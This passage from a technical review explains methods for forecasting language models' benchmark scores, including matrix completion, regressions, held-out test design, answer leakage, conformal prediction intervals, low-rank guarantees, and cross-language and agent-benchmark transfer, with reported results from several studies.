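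Most of the system's advantage comes from programming, where its error was 14.2 points and GPT-4.1's was 39.8. On the other five tasks, the system's error averaged 9.7 points and GPT-4.1's averaged 10.6, and GPT-4.1 alone forecast mathematics scores more accurately. The agents' code ran successfully only 31% of the time, or 55% with retries, so the regressions can't have contributed to every forecast. Mittal and colleagues compared the system with five others, all based on language models, but not with a simple average of the scores on each task. Without that comparison, an error of 5.1 points on summarisation is hard to judge, since summarisation scores may all be close together.

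As with BenchPress, identifying the best model or language was harder. The system did so in only 21.6% of the comparison questions, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4.1 alone.

None of the five situations involves a completely unfamiliar task. Even in the last row, the papers contain results for other models on the same kind of task in other languages. The method would have fewer related results to use for Contract law, although it might find some from older legal tests.

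### What each approach needs and how answers can leak

| Approach | Needed from the new benchmark | Needed from the target model | How the answer can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | The questions | Its answers to thousands of rated questions | The rater is also the target model |
| Written description | A plan of the task and its scoring | Its name, and a forecaster that knows about it | Remembered results; wording influenced by the score |
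| Related published results | The task, the language and the scoring rule | Published results for it or for similar models | Remembered results; papers that repeat the score |

Leakage through memory is the hardest kind to rule out, because removing a paper from a searchable collection doesn't remove it from what the searching model learned in training. GPT-4.1 may have been trained on some of the results that Mittal and colleagues hid. It clearly didn't recall most of them, or its forecasts without the full system would have been better. The full system used the same model, so memory alone can't explain why it did better, but a long investigation might bring back results that a single prompt does not. Hiding names helps, as it did when GPT-5.5 forecast scores from those of similar models, but a detailed description can still identify a well-known benchmark.

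Blocking the original paper doesn't fully prevent retrieval of the score, which might also appear in later papers, surveys, leaderboards or news articles. Park and colleagues accept that they can't exclude this indirect leakage.

Demand ratings are safer in this respect because the rater never has to produce a score. But the models being tested may have memorised some of the predictor's training questions, which all come from public benchmarks. A predictor trained on the models' answers would then overestimate their performance on unpublished questions. The atypicality scale is meant to correct for this, but it depends on GPT-4o's guess about whether a question has appeared elsewhere.

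The most convincing test is to record a forecast before anyone has run the benchmark. The 79 recent results that Park and colleagues collected come close, but researchers had already measured those scores, and the descriptions came from the papers that reported them.

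## Testing a forecasting method and estimating its error

Researchers mostly test forecasting methods by hiding some existing scores and predicting them, because recording forecasts in advance means waiting for the results. The accuracy they report depends heavily on which scores they hide. In the BIG-bench experiments by Ye and colleagues, the same approach explained 95% of the variation in one set of hidden scores and 15% in another.

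### What the BIG-bench tests hid

Ye and colleagues collected 56,143 records, each giving one model's score on one task with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 worked examples in the prompt. The 51 models come from six families: GPT-3, PaLM, Gopher and three versions of a Google family called BIG-G. The 313 tasks exclude those with fewer than 100 questions and those on which every model scored zero. About 70% of the possible combinations of model, task and number of examples have a score, a much higher share than in tables compiled from public release documents.

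Each predictor received a model's family and size, the task and the number of examples. The simplest added the model's general score level to the task's. The others included matrix factorisation, averages over similar models or tasks, collections of decision trees, and a small neural network. The network received families and tasks only as labels, so it had to learn about each from past scores. It could not have learned anything about a task missing from the fitting data.

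Ye and colleagues tested the predictors by hiding records in five ways. In the first four, they hid a random tenth of the records or of the groups described. The table gives R-squared for three of the predictors.

| Hidden | Closest evidence still visible | Neural network | Boosted trees | General levels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single records | Same model and task, different number of examples | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
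| All of a model's records on a task | Other sizes in the family on that task | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| All sizes in a family on a task, for one number of examples | Same models and task, different number of examples | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| All of a family's records on a task | Other families on that task | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| A group of families on a group of tasks | Other families on those tasks; the same families on other tasks | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

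For the last test, Ye and colleagues divided the families into three groups and the tasks into three groups, then hid one group of families' scores on one group of tasks. The fitting data still included those families' scores on other tasks and other families' scores on the hidden tasks. This is a good imitation of predicting scores for a new model family that has taken some of the tests. It provides little evidence about predictions for a new benchmark because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, every task still appears in the fitting data. The families were also closely related. If each group contained two of them, any hidden version of BIG-G had at least one other version in the fitting data.

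For the neural network, root mean squared error rose from 5.0 points in the first test to 8.4 in the last. R-squared fell only from 0.95 to 0.86, but the average correlation between forecast and actual scores within a task fell from 0.82 to 0.62. The drop in correlation matters more to someone comparing models on one task.

Sudden improvements also looked easy to forecast in the random test. R-squared was 0.94 for tasks that earlier research had labelled emergent and 0.95 for the others. One of the five most predictable tasks was a form of modified arithmetic on which scores jump as models get larger. Ye and colleagues suspect that the network's training data already included the jump, either from other models or from the same model with a different number of examples in the prompt.

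Forecasting a larger model's performance was much harder. R-squared was 0.70 with the largest GPT-3 held out. With the largest PaLM held out, it fell to 0.15, and the root mean squared error was 27 points. PaLM has only three sizes, so the forecast had only two smaller models from which to estimate how the family improves with scale.

The PaLM test also shows how easily a tester can let information leak. Ye and colleagues first chose the network's settings using a tenth of the fitting records. When they instead chose the settings using a tenth of the largest PaLM's own scores, without fitting the network to those scores, R-squared rose from 0.15 to 0.57 and the error fell by 8 points.

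Many of the network's worst forecasts were too high. In several cases it forecast a sudden improvement as model size increased, but the improvement did not happen. Ye and colleagues found these cases by looking for very low R-squared values, which occur most easily when a model family's actual scores barely vary. These cases therefore don't show how common overestimates are. Observational scaling laws underestimated performance on agent benchmarks, so a forecaster has to check the direction of the errors for each method.

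### Choosing a small set of tasks without fooling oneself

Ye and colleagues also searched for a small set of tasks whose results would best predict a new model family's scores on the rest. For each set size, from 4 to 42 tasks, they tried 5,000 random sets and kept the best. They compared these best sets with BIG-bench Hard (24 tasks) and BIG-bench Lite (42 tasks), which researchers already used as shorter versions of BIG-bench.

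Eight well-chosen tasks predicted performance as well as all 24 in BIG-bench Hard, and so did 16 tasks picked at random. BIG-bench Hard was not designed for forecasting, and its tasks are all difficult in a similar way. Forecasts from it ranked a 2-billion-parameter BIG-G model ahead of GPT-3 Large, but GPT-3 Large did better on more of the full set of tasks. Forecasts from a better set of 24 tasks ranked the two models correctly.

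Choosing varied tasks worked nearly as well as searching for the best set. Ye and colleagues grouped tasks that the neural network had learned to treat alike and took one from the middle of each group. The resulting sets matched or beat the best of the 5,000 random sets.

Ye and colleagues chose sets of tasks using one model family and tested them on another, to avoid favouring sets that suit only the models used to find them. They averaged the results over all 30 ways of assigning those two roles among six families, but to save time they ran the search with only one. They think this may be why adding the best remaining task one at a time gave unstable results, with accuracy sometimes falling as the set grew.

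### When new models are stronger than the old ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies an easier problem than forecasting an unseen benchmark. It forecasts a model's score on a whole benchmark from the model's graded answers to 50 of the questions. The paper compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using at least 84 models on each.

The simplest method estimates a model's full score as the share of 50 random questions the model answers correctly. A second method also uses 50 random questions, but fits a regression to other models' answers to predict the full score from the results on those 50. The table gives the average absolute error, in points, for some of the methods. In the first column of results, the models whose scores were predicted were a random quarter of all the models. In the second, the fitting data contained only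 the weakest half of the models, and the predictions were for the strongest 30%.

| Method | Random target models | Stronger target models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the target models were chosen at random, regression cut the error by well over a third, and a long search for the best questions added little improvement. When the target models were stronger than those used to fit the regression, its error was about three times that of the plain average. Running more questions hardly helped the regression, because they couldn't correct a relationship learned from weaker models. With 200 questions, the plain average was off by 2.0 points and the regression by 11.1.

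The corrected average held up better. It is a version of augmented inverse propensity weighting, a technique from statistics. A regression first predicts, from other models' answers, how likely the target model is to get each question right. The forecast for a benchmark with $N$ questions, of which the model has answered $n$, is then

$$\text{score on the sample} + \frac{N-n}{N}\,\big(\text{average prediction for the rest} - \text{average prediction for the sample}\big)$$

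Suppose a model answers 50 questions from a 1,000-question benchmark and gets 60% right. The regression predicts 62% for those 50 and 57% for the other 950, so the sampled questions are probably a little easier than the rest. The forecast is $60 + 0.95\times(57-62)$, or about 55%. If the regression had been 10 points too low on every question, the difference between its two predictions would be the same, so the forecast would still be 55%. The forecast starts from the model's own score and uses the other models' results only to adjust for which questions were sampled.

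The improvement was modest, from 4.6 points to 4.0 with stronger targets, and it disappeared with 200 questions. The test with stronger targets was also severe, because it left out a fifth of the models and so always created a gap in ability between the fitting data and the targets. A new release is usually closer to existing models than that, so errors of 13 points may overstate the error to expect in practice.

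To find out why methods failed, Zhang and colleagues measured how similar each target model was to the models in the fitting data. Two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of the questions by chance, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger when the target model was less similar to the models in the fitting data.

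Like the regression from 50 questions, a regression from another benchmark, such as from GPQA to a coding test, assumes that a new model will follow the relationship found in earlier models. The forecaster also has no graded answers from the target benchmark, so they can't calculate the corrected average to set the forecast's level.

Experiments with BenchPress support the same conclusion. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the target model's, and the forecasts got worse. They also divided the models into three groups by release date and forecast the scores of the newest group. Fitting the method to the middle group gave better forecasts than fitting it to the oldest.

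The two studies of past scores seem to disagree about strong models. Ye and colleagues found larger models harder to forecast, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos found higher-scoring models easier. This is probably because BIG-bench included few models comparable to its largest ones, while a public matrix from 2026 contains many strong models with many scores each.

### A test that matches the intended use

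These results suggest a procedure for testing any forecasting method:

1. Hide what will be unknown when someone uses the method. To fill occasional gaps, hide single cells. For a new model, hide its whole row except the few scores it will have. For an unscored benchmark, hide the whole column. For an unfamiliar type of task, hide every column of that type.
2. Choose a date for the imagined forecast, then remove every model released and every score published after it.
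3. Remove near-duplicates of the hidden scores, such as the same model at another level of effort or another version of the same benchmark.
4. Choose the method's settings using only the scores that remain.
5. Make the same forecasts with simple averages.
6. Report the error for each benchmark as well as for all of them together.

The choice of which scores to hide usually affects the estimated error most. Hiding 200 random cells tests a method's ability to fill gaps in the table 200 times. Hiding a benchmark's whole column of 40 scores produces 40 errors, but the method may have misjudged the benchmark's difficulty once and repeated that mistake for every model. Measuring how well a method forecasts new benchmarks therefore requires hiding many columns, preferably for benchmarks from different developers.

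A date cutoff is hard to enforce because a score matrix records models' release dates more reliably than the dates of individual scores. Developers often run older models on a new benchmark for comparison, so an older model's score may postdate the cutoff. The new-release test of BenchPress had this weakness. Registering formulas or forecasts beforehand, as Ruan and colleagues did in May 2024, avoids the problem.

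Near-duplicate benchmarks need a separate check because whether to keep them as predictors depends on how the forecast will be used. A developer who always runs the text-only version of Humanity's Last Exam can reasonably use that score to forecast the full test. But in a test of how well the method forecasts a benchmark unlike the others, including the text-only score would make the method look more accurate than it is, because the two scores are so closely related.

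The baseline should be the best forecast a sensible person could make without the method. The benchmark's average score is a weak baseline for a leading new model, which will nearly always score above it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used a version that adjusts the benchmark's average for the model's overall strength. For a successor to an existing model, the predecessor's score is another good baseline. For a benchmark with no scores yet, the baseline has to be something like the average score on past benchmarks.

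### A high R-squared and a poor forecast

Pooling the results can hide a complete failure on one benchmark. In this invented example, three models have taken three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Actual scores | Forecasts | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 88, 90, 92 | 89, 90, 91 | 0.75 |
| Algebra | 40, 50, 60 | 42, 50, 57 | 0.94 |
| Planning | 5, 10, 15 | 15, 10, 5 | −3.00 |
| All nine scores | | | 0.98 |

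The Planning forecasts rank the best model last and the worst first, yet R-squared across all nine scores is 0.98 and the median absolute error is 1 point. R-squared is high because most of the variation in scores comes from Spelling being easy and Planning being hard. Predicting each benchmark's average score for every model would give an R-squared of 0.97 without distinguishing between the models.

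A similar effect helps explain the BIG-bench results. In the hardest of the five tests, a predictor that used only the general score level of each model and each task reached 0.62. The neural network reached 0.86, which is a real improvement over 0.62 but a much smaller one than it would be over zero.

The best method can also depend on the measure. On randomly hidden BIG-bench records, boosted trees and the neural network had the same R-squared, but within a task the trees' forecasts correlated better with the actual scores (0.86 against 0.82). Ye and colleagues found that the trees made very large errors more often, and R-squared weights such errors heavily. They recommend the network for forecasting exact scores and trees for ranking.

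BenchPress's errors also vary a lot by benchmark and by model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and calculated each miss as a percentage of the actual score. The median miss was below 15% for 35 of the 49 benchmarks they assessed this way, which leaves 14 with larger typical errors. Among the 84 models, 74 were below 15%, but the least predictable model had about 40 times the error of the most predictable one. (Percentages make errors on hard benchmarks look large. A 3-point miss is 5% of a score of 60 and 30% of a score of 10.)

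Forecasts for a benchmark were clearly worse when models' scores on it were widely spread, when few models had been tested on it, and when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the other benchmarks whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.85 with its own. A forecaster can check all three factors before relying on a forecast, although the spread and the correlations are uncertain when a benchmark has only a handful of scores.

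### Estimating the error of a single forecast

Zeng and Papailiopoulos turned these features into a reliability score for each of BenchPress's forecasts. A small neural network estimates the size of each forecast's error from two kinds of evidence. The first is how much the forecasts of other good methods differ for the same cell. The second is the amount of relevant data in the matrix, such as how many scores are known for the model and the benchmark, and how strongly each correlates with the models or benchmarks most similar to it.

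They sorted the hidden scores by estimated error and measured the actual error of the most trusted ones:

| Forecasts kept | Median absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Most trusted 20% | 1.83 |
| Most trusted 40% | 2.51 |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.10 |

The median error across all forecasts was about 4.6 points, so the score identifies more accurate forecasts. The reliability network uses the spread of a benchmark's known scores, so some of these forecasts may be accurate only because models score about the same on the benchmark. Comparing BenchPress with the benchmark average on the same fifth of the cells would show how much the method improves on that average.

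A reliability score ranks forecasts but doesn't give a range for the result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated ranges with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide how wide an interval should be:

1. Take past forecasts whose actual scores are now known, and divide each absolute error by the error that the reliability network had estimated.
2. Find the number $q$ that 90% of these ratios do not exceed.
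3. For a new forecast $\hat s$ with estimated error $r$, give the interval $\hat s \pm q\,r$.

If $q$ is 2.5, the interval around a forecast of 70 runs from 65 to 75 when the estimated error is 2 points, and from 50 to 90 when it is 8 points.

The 90% comes from a ranking argument. Suppose there are 99 past ratios, and the new case is no different in kind from the old ones. When all 100 ratios are sorted, the new one is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest past ratio is 90%. The argument works for any forecasting method and any distribution of errors, but only if the new case resembles the past ones.

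BenchPress's 90% intervals were about 27 points wide, and its 80% intervals about 20. A 90% interval could run from 58 to 85, for example, which is far less precise than a reader might expect from the median error of 4.6 points. Disagreement between methods alone gave 90% intervals of 27.4 points, so using both kinds of evidence made little difference to the width.

In one check of their 80% prediction intervals, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used 23 benchmarks that each had scores for at least 30 models. For each benchmark, they left between 5 and 20 scores visible, forecast ten other scores, and set the interval width using only the other benchmarks. The intervals contained close to 80% of the actual scores, as they should, regardless of how many scores were visible. The median interval was 32 points wide with 5 visible scores and 23 points wide with 20.

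That 80% is an average, which can hide poor results on unusual benchmarks. Suppose four fifths of all forecasts are for familiar benchmarks, and 97% of the actual scores on those fall inside the 90% intervals. If only 62% do so on the less familiar benchmarks, the overall figure is still 90%. The 23 benchmarks in the check were all popular, so the check doesn't show how often the intervals would contain the actual score on a benchmark unlike those.

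A forecaster therefore has to take past errors from a test that matches the intended use. Intervals based on randomly hidden cells will probably be too narrow for a new generation of models, because those cells are easier to predict. Errors from past forecasts of new releases would be more suitable, but one model's 40 errors tend to be correlated, so they provide less evidence than 40 independent cases. With one error from each of 27 releases, a 90% interval would have to use the second-largest ratio, and a single unusual release could change its width considerably.

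A statistical model of the scores can also produce intervals. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to produce intervals for untested members of a model family. For example, it can use the scores of Qwen 2 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters to give a range for another Qwen 2 model's score on MMLU. The method draws many plausible values for the family's underlying ability and the statistical model's other unknown quantities, then collects the scores they imply. It doesn't need a large stock of past forecasting errors, but the range can be wrong if the larger models improve in a way the equations don't allow for.

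### What low-rank theory guarantees

Some researchers have tried to prove how accurate forecasts must be if a few factors explain all the scores. In *Certifiable Evaluation*, presented at the 2026 ICML workshop *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues assume that each score is a weighted sum of a model's $r$ capabilities plus noise, with weights that depend on the task.

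The first result is that someone who runs fewer than $r$ tasks can't guarantee anything useful about the others. Suppose there are two capabilities, reading and calculation, each between 0 and 100. A model scores 60 on a task that needs only reading. Another task needs both equally, so the model's score on it will be 30 plus half of its unknown calculation ability, which puts the score anywhere from 30 to 80. Testing reading more carefully won't narrow that range.

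Running $r$ tasks is sufficient only if they differ enough from one another. If the second probe depends 90% on reading and 10% on calculation, a 1-point error in its score shifts the estimate of calculation by 10 points and the forecast for the mixed task by 5. With a probe that tests only calculation, the same error would shift the mixed-task forecast by half a point. Karuturi and colleagues derive intervals that widen in the same way when the chosen tasks are too alike, and also in proportion to the noise.

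They use this to select tasks that give narrow prediction intervals, much as Ruan and colleagues selected models. In a matrix of 157 models and 86 tasks, selecting tasks this way made the intervals half as wide as selecting them at random. The share of actual scores inside the 95% intervals was within 0.8 percentage points of 95%.

They estimate that the matrix has a rank of about eight, whereas two factors gave the best forecasts on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's sparser matrix. The guarantee depends on this number. If eight capabilities affect the scores but a forecaster assumes two, the calculation leaves out the other six and the intervals can be far too narrow. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new task that depends on a ninth capability, and a forecaster couldn't detect this from the existing scores.

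The guarantee also requires the noise to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that very large errors are at least about as rare as in a normal distribution. Scores between 0 and 100 always meet this condition for some noise level. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a few of their forecasts missed by far more than the rest, and a noise level high enough to allow for such misses would make the intervals very wide.

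The weights for an unscored benchmark have to come from outside the matrix, for instance from a demand profile, and the proof doesn't cover errors in them.

*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) proves a different kind of result, for votes that compare pairs of models, like those on Chatbot Arena. It assumes a low-rank table of hidden abilities, with one row per model and one column per category of task. The chance that model $a$ beats model $b$ in a category is the logistic function of $a$'s ability minus $b$'s, so a gap of 1 gives the better model a 73% chance of winning. Votes depend only on these gaps, so they don't determine a model's absolute level of ability, let alone its percentage score on a benchmark.

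The method estimates a chosen quantity, such as the gap between two models at coding. It fits the table to most of the votes, uses the rest to correct the estimate, and repeats this until it has used every vote for correction. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun prove that with enough votes, the remaining error follows a normal distribution, so ordinary confidence intervals become accurate. They also show how to adjust for lopsided contests, which carry little information. When one model has a 95% chance of winning, a vote gives about a fifth as much information as a vote between equals. The adjustment lets the proof work with fewer votes, but the intervals may be wider than the best possible ones.

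Besides low rank, the proofs require abilities within a fixed range and many more votes than models or categories. They also assume incoherence, meaning that no factor is concentrated in one model or category. This rules out an ability that only one category tests, since votes in other categories would contain no information about it.

People don't vote evenly across models and categories, so the method gives each vote a weight. If votes on coding are four times as common as they would be in an even sample, each one counts a quarter as much. This doesn't work for a category with no votes, because the calculation would divide by zero.

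## How forecasts do on new types of task

Matrix completion and regression use only benchmark scores, not subject matter, so a task is new to these methods when its scores don't correlate with those on any existing benchmark. A tax law benchmark may be easy to forecast from tests of maths, coding and science, because the models that do well on those tests may also do well on tax law.

### Subject matters less than correlation

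Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this by deleting parts of their matrix. For each target benchmark, they hid some of the known scores and forecast them with BenchPress. They then deleted a group of other benchmarks, forecast the same hidden scores again, and compared the two errors for each target. The p-values below give the probability of a change in error at least as large as the observed one if the deletion had no effect.

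| Deleted before the second forecast | p-value, error in points | p-value, error as a percentage of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Every neighbour benchmark with a correlation of 0.85 or more | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Three quarters of the scores that link the target to its closest neighbour | 0.035 | 0.209 |
| Every benchmark in the same category | 0.725 | 0.832 |

An effect counted as real only if both p-values were below 0.01. Deleting the neighbours clearly made forecasts worse, but deleting every benchmark on the same subject made no detectable difference, probably because strong correlations often cross subjects. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, correlates strongly with the AIME maths contest, so a forecaster without any other maths results can still estimate a model's AIME score well from its SWE-bench Verified score.

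The category test covered only 43 benchmarks, so it could have missed a small effect, and a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. The neighbour test deletes the most useful columns by design, and for some benchmarks it may delete a large part of the matrix. Comparing it with a test that deletes the same number of columns at random would show how much of the extra error comes from having less data.

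In both tests, BenchPress could still use a few other models' scores on the target benchmark. The results therefore don't show that a forecaster could do without related tests when no model has been run on the benchmark.

### Finding neighbours requires scores

If novelty means a lack of correlated benchmarks, a forecaster can't measure it until some models have been scored on the new benchmark. Calculating a correlation requires scores from the same models on both the new benchmark and an existing one.

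The first few scores on a new benchmark don't help much, because unrelated benchmarks can correlate strongly by chance when they have few models in common. If two unrelated benchmarks have normally distributed scores and five models in common, there is a 7% chance that their correlation will be at least 0.85 in either direction. Someone who compares a new benchmark with 20 unrelated ones has about a 76% chance of finding at least one such correlation. With ten models in common, that chance drops to about 4%.

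The matrix may be less connected than it looks. Of the 132 benchmarks that share at least five models with another benchmark, 127 have a correlation of 0.85 or more with at least one other, and the median correlation between a benchmark and its closest neighbour is 0.97. GDPval, which tests office work, and WideSearch, which tests web research, are one of the strongest pairs, with a correlation of 0.99, but only five models have results on both, all of them leading models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that this correlation doesn't mean skill at one predicts skill at the other.

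The five benchmarks without a strong neighbour cover safety, long-context recall (MRCR v1), health advice (HealthBench), document reading (OmniDocBench 1.5) and complicated software calls (ComplexFuncBench). HealthBench's strongest correlation is −0.79, with a long-context test. No one would have predicted this from a description of HealthBench, and it may be an accident of which models were run on both.

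Before a benchmark has any scores, a forecaster has to rely on the characteristics of its tasks. A task's demand profile is a better guide to performance than its subject, which is a poor one. But in the study by Zhou and colleagues, demand profiles separated successes from failures less well on new benchmarks than on familiar ones.

### Some models are much harder to forecast

BenchPress's error varies about 40-fold between models. It is fairly close to the median of 7.6% of the score for most models, and it is far higher for only a few.

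As with benchmarks, forecasts depend on close matches, but a shared developer seems to matter less. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other models made by the target's developer, the effect was unclear (p = 0.094 and 0.011, with a threshold of 0.01). The second p-value is close enough to the threshold that a modest effect is quite possible, and the persistent pattern in Claude models' results suggests that the developer sometimes matters.

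Reasoning models were easier to forecast than others. They also make up 51 of the 82 models in the matrix with a recorded type, so they have more potential matches. Including recent models in the fitting data also improved the forecasts, even when BenchPress was given only three scores for each new model.

The target model usually has scores on other benchmarks, so a forecaster can check in advance whether any earlier model has a similar pattern of strengths. If none does, forecasts for the target model deserve less trust, even on familiar tasks. On an unfamiliar task, the forecaster may have neither a similar model nor a related benchmark.

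### Leaving out a whole language

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) studied one well-defined way a task can be new, a change of language. They started with 100 templates for school maths problems, in which names and numbers can change, and produced versions in 15 languages, including Icelandic, Japanese and Marathi. Native speakers prepared the translations with help from language models and adapted details such as currencies. The test has 20 problems per template in each language, or 30,000 in total. The reasoning stays the same across languages, so a lower score in Marathi can't be due to harder maths.

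They ran 46 models, counting a model with reasoning switched on and off as two. In simplified form, their statistical model of the chance $p$ that model $m$ solves a problem from template $t$ in language $l$ is

$$\text{logit}(p_{mlt}) = F_{ml} + a_m + c_t + d_l + e_{ml}$$

The term $F_{ml}$ combines known features, including the model's size, whether it uses reasoning, how many web pages exist in the language, and how much the language's grammar differs from that of English. The next two terms are the model's general strength and the template's difficulty. The term $d_l$ is the effect of the language that the features don't explain, and $e_{ml}$ is the unexpected strength or weakness of one model in one language.

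For a 7-billion-parameter model without reasoning, ten times as many web pages in a language adds about 0.9 to the logit of the score, which raises a score of 50% to 71%. A larger model can compensate for a lack of text. A 32-billion-parameter model is estimated to do about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model does in English.

To test the forecasts, they removed each language's scores in turn, fitted the equation to the other 14 languages, and predicted the missing scores with $d_l$ and $e_{ml}$ set to zero. The predicted average score of all models in the removed language was off by 3.2 points on average, a 63% improvement on using their scores in the other languages. For a single model, the average error was 5.98 points, a 39% improvement.

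Some forecasts were far off. The forecast for Apertus-70B in English was 75%, but the model scored 23%, despite averaging 58% in the other languages. The smaller Apertus-8B also did worse in English than in the other languages, which would have been a useful warning, but the test hid all English scores from the forecast. A formatting problem may have caused the low English scores, because answers in the wrong format counted as failures. Several large models also did much worse in Estonian than expected. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct scored 19% in Estonian, compared with an average of 73% across all the languages except English.

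This is a favourable case for forecasting a new type of task, because the equation used each model's results on the same problems in 14 other languages, and anyone can look up how much web text a language has. No equally simple measurement would show how a new kind of agent task relates to existing ones. Enevoldsen and colleagues caution that the factors behind transfer between languages may differ outside school maths.

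### Forecasting difficulty and forecasting exceptions

The gap between 3.2 and 5.98 points reflects two different forecasting problems. One is to judge how hard the task will be for models in general. The other is to identify the particular models that will do unexpectedly well or badly. If $D$ is the typical error in the forecast of the task's difficulty and $S$ is the typical size of the surprises for individual models, and the two are independent, then the typical errors are

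$$\text{one model: } \sqrt{D^2+S^2} \qquad \text{average of } n \text{ models: } \sqrt{D^2+\frac{S^2}{n}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 points and $S$ is 8. The forecast for one model is typically off by 8.9 points, while the forecast for the average of 40 models is off by only 4.2. The model-specific surprises largely cancel in the average, as they do in averages over many tasks, but someone who wants to use one of those models still faces the full 8.9-point error.

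In the multilingual data, the language features explained 92% of the variation in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models performed in those languages. The unexplained part of a language's difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the logit scale, which moves a score of 50% by about 6 points. The unexplained part for a particular model in a particular language has a standard deviation of 0.58, or about 14 points.

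A small sample of results from the target language can reveal these exceptions, although it breaks the no-label condition:

| Templates tested in the target language | Average error for one model (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 |
| 1 | 8.38 |
| 2 | 7.02 |
| 5 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 2.73 |

The 20 problems from each template make a poor sample because they differ mainly in their names and numbers, and a model that fails one will often fail most of the others. The forecasts were worse with one or two templates than with none, and ten templates were needed for a large improvement.

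For agent benchmarks, the order of the models can be easier to predict than their scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used results on some of a benchmark's tasks to predict results on the whole benchmark, across eight benchmarks and five ways of dividing the data. The rank correlation between forecasts and results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. R-squared, which penalises forecasts for being too high or too low overall, fell from 0.90 to as little as 0.54, and was 0.65 when the software around the model changed. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, R-squared was negative in one set-up, although the rank correlation was above 0.90.

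In the multilingual study, by contrast, difficulty was easier to predict. The results differ because the forecasters had different information. The number of web pages in a language helps a lot in predicting its difficulty but little in explaining why one model fails. Results on a few agent tasks show which models are strongest, but a change in the tasks or the software can raise or lower all their scores together. With a new type of task, a forecaster may have neither kind of information.

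### Forecasting one agent benchmark from others

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected unusually consistent data on agents for *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They converted existing benchmarks to a common format and ran eight models on 54 of them, at a cost of more than $300,000. Each model ran in two agent programs, a general one called Terminus-2 and one from the model's developer, such as Claude Code. The matrix of results has 16 rows and no empty cells.

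They then hid a random half of the scores in each row and forecast them. Their method blends two that Zeng and Papailiopoulos had tested, giving 60% of the weight to regressions on up to five of the most closely related benchmarks and 40% to Soft-Impute with two factors.

| Method | Median absolute error (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 0.117 |
| Regression on related benchmarks | 0.081 |
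| Soft-Impute | 0.069 |
| Blend | 0.063 |

The blend's error of 6.3 points is 46% lower than the error from using benchmark averages. This shows that existing agent benchmarks overlap a great deal, so a company that has run half of them can make a reasonable guess at the rest. But the method could use other rows' scores on every benchmark, so its accuracy isn't evidence that forecasts transfer to dissimilar tasks. The earlier agent forecasts by Ruan and colleagues have the same limitation, as does even the hardest BIG-bench split used by Ye and colleagues.

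For about half of the hidden scores, the same model's score on the same benchmark in the other agent program was also visible. Shi and colleagues found that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of program, so copying the visible score might have been a strong forecast by itself. The benchmark average is a much weaker baseline. A test for new models would have to hide each model's rows for both programs together.

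The regressions also had very little data. With half the scores hidden, two benchmarks shared only about four visible rows on average. Predictors chosen from 53 candidates on the basis of four points will often fit only by chance, which may be why Soft-Impute did better.

The overall figure is the median across benchmarks, and some of them were much harder to forecast than others. The median error was 22 points on ResearchCodeBench, where agents implement ideas from research papers; 20 on FinanceAgent; and 17 on LAB-Bench, a biology test. It was only 0.4 points on HumanEvalFix, which tests repairing short programs.

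A low error doesn't always mean that other benchmarks contain the same information. Shi and colleagues also searched for benchmarks that rank the models differently from one another, and found 12 whose pairwise rank correlations were all below 0.7 in absolute value. Two of these, BFCL (software calls) and StrongReject (refusal of harmful requests), were also among the easiest to forecast, with errors of about 3 points. The models' scores on each must have been close together, so a forecast could be accurate without ranking the models correctly.

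The 12 benchmarks are further evidence that a benchmark's subject is a poor guide to its novelty. Four of them come from the scientific research category and three from mathematics and reasoning. Noise can also make a benchmark look unusual. CodePDE, the first one chosen, has only five tasks, and SLDBench has eight, so a few lucky or unlucky results could change how they rank the models.

A proper test of transfer holds out the whole target benchmark. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does this for coding agents, fitting on three benchmarks and testing on a fourth, either SWE-bench Pro or GSO, in which agents must make software faster. It includes only agents whose language model and surrounding software appear in the fitting data, which separates the problem of a new benchmark from that of a new agent. However, all four benchmarks involve programming, and forecasts are scored only on whether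 solved tasks received higher probabilities than failed ones, so they could score well even if the probabilities were far too high or too low.

*PACE* forecasts agent scores from ordinary questions, but Song and colleagues choose those questions using models already tested on the agent benchmark.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Forecasts can also be wrong because developers have prepared their models for different tasks. If two models have the same maths score but one gained 10 points from training on very similar problems, that model will probably do worse than forecast on a test where the training doesn't help.

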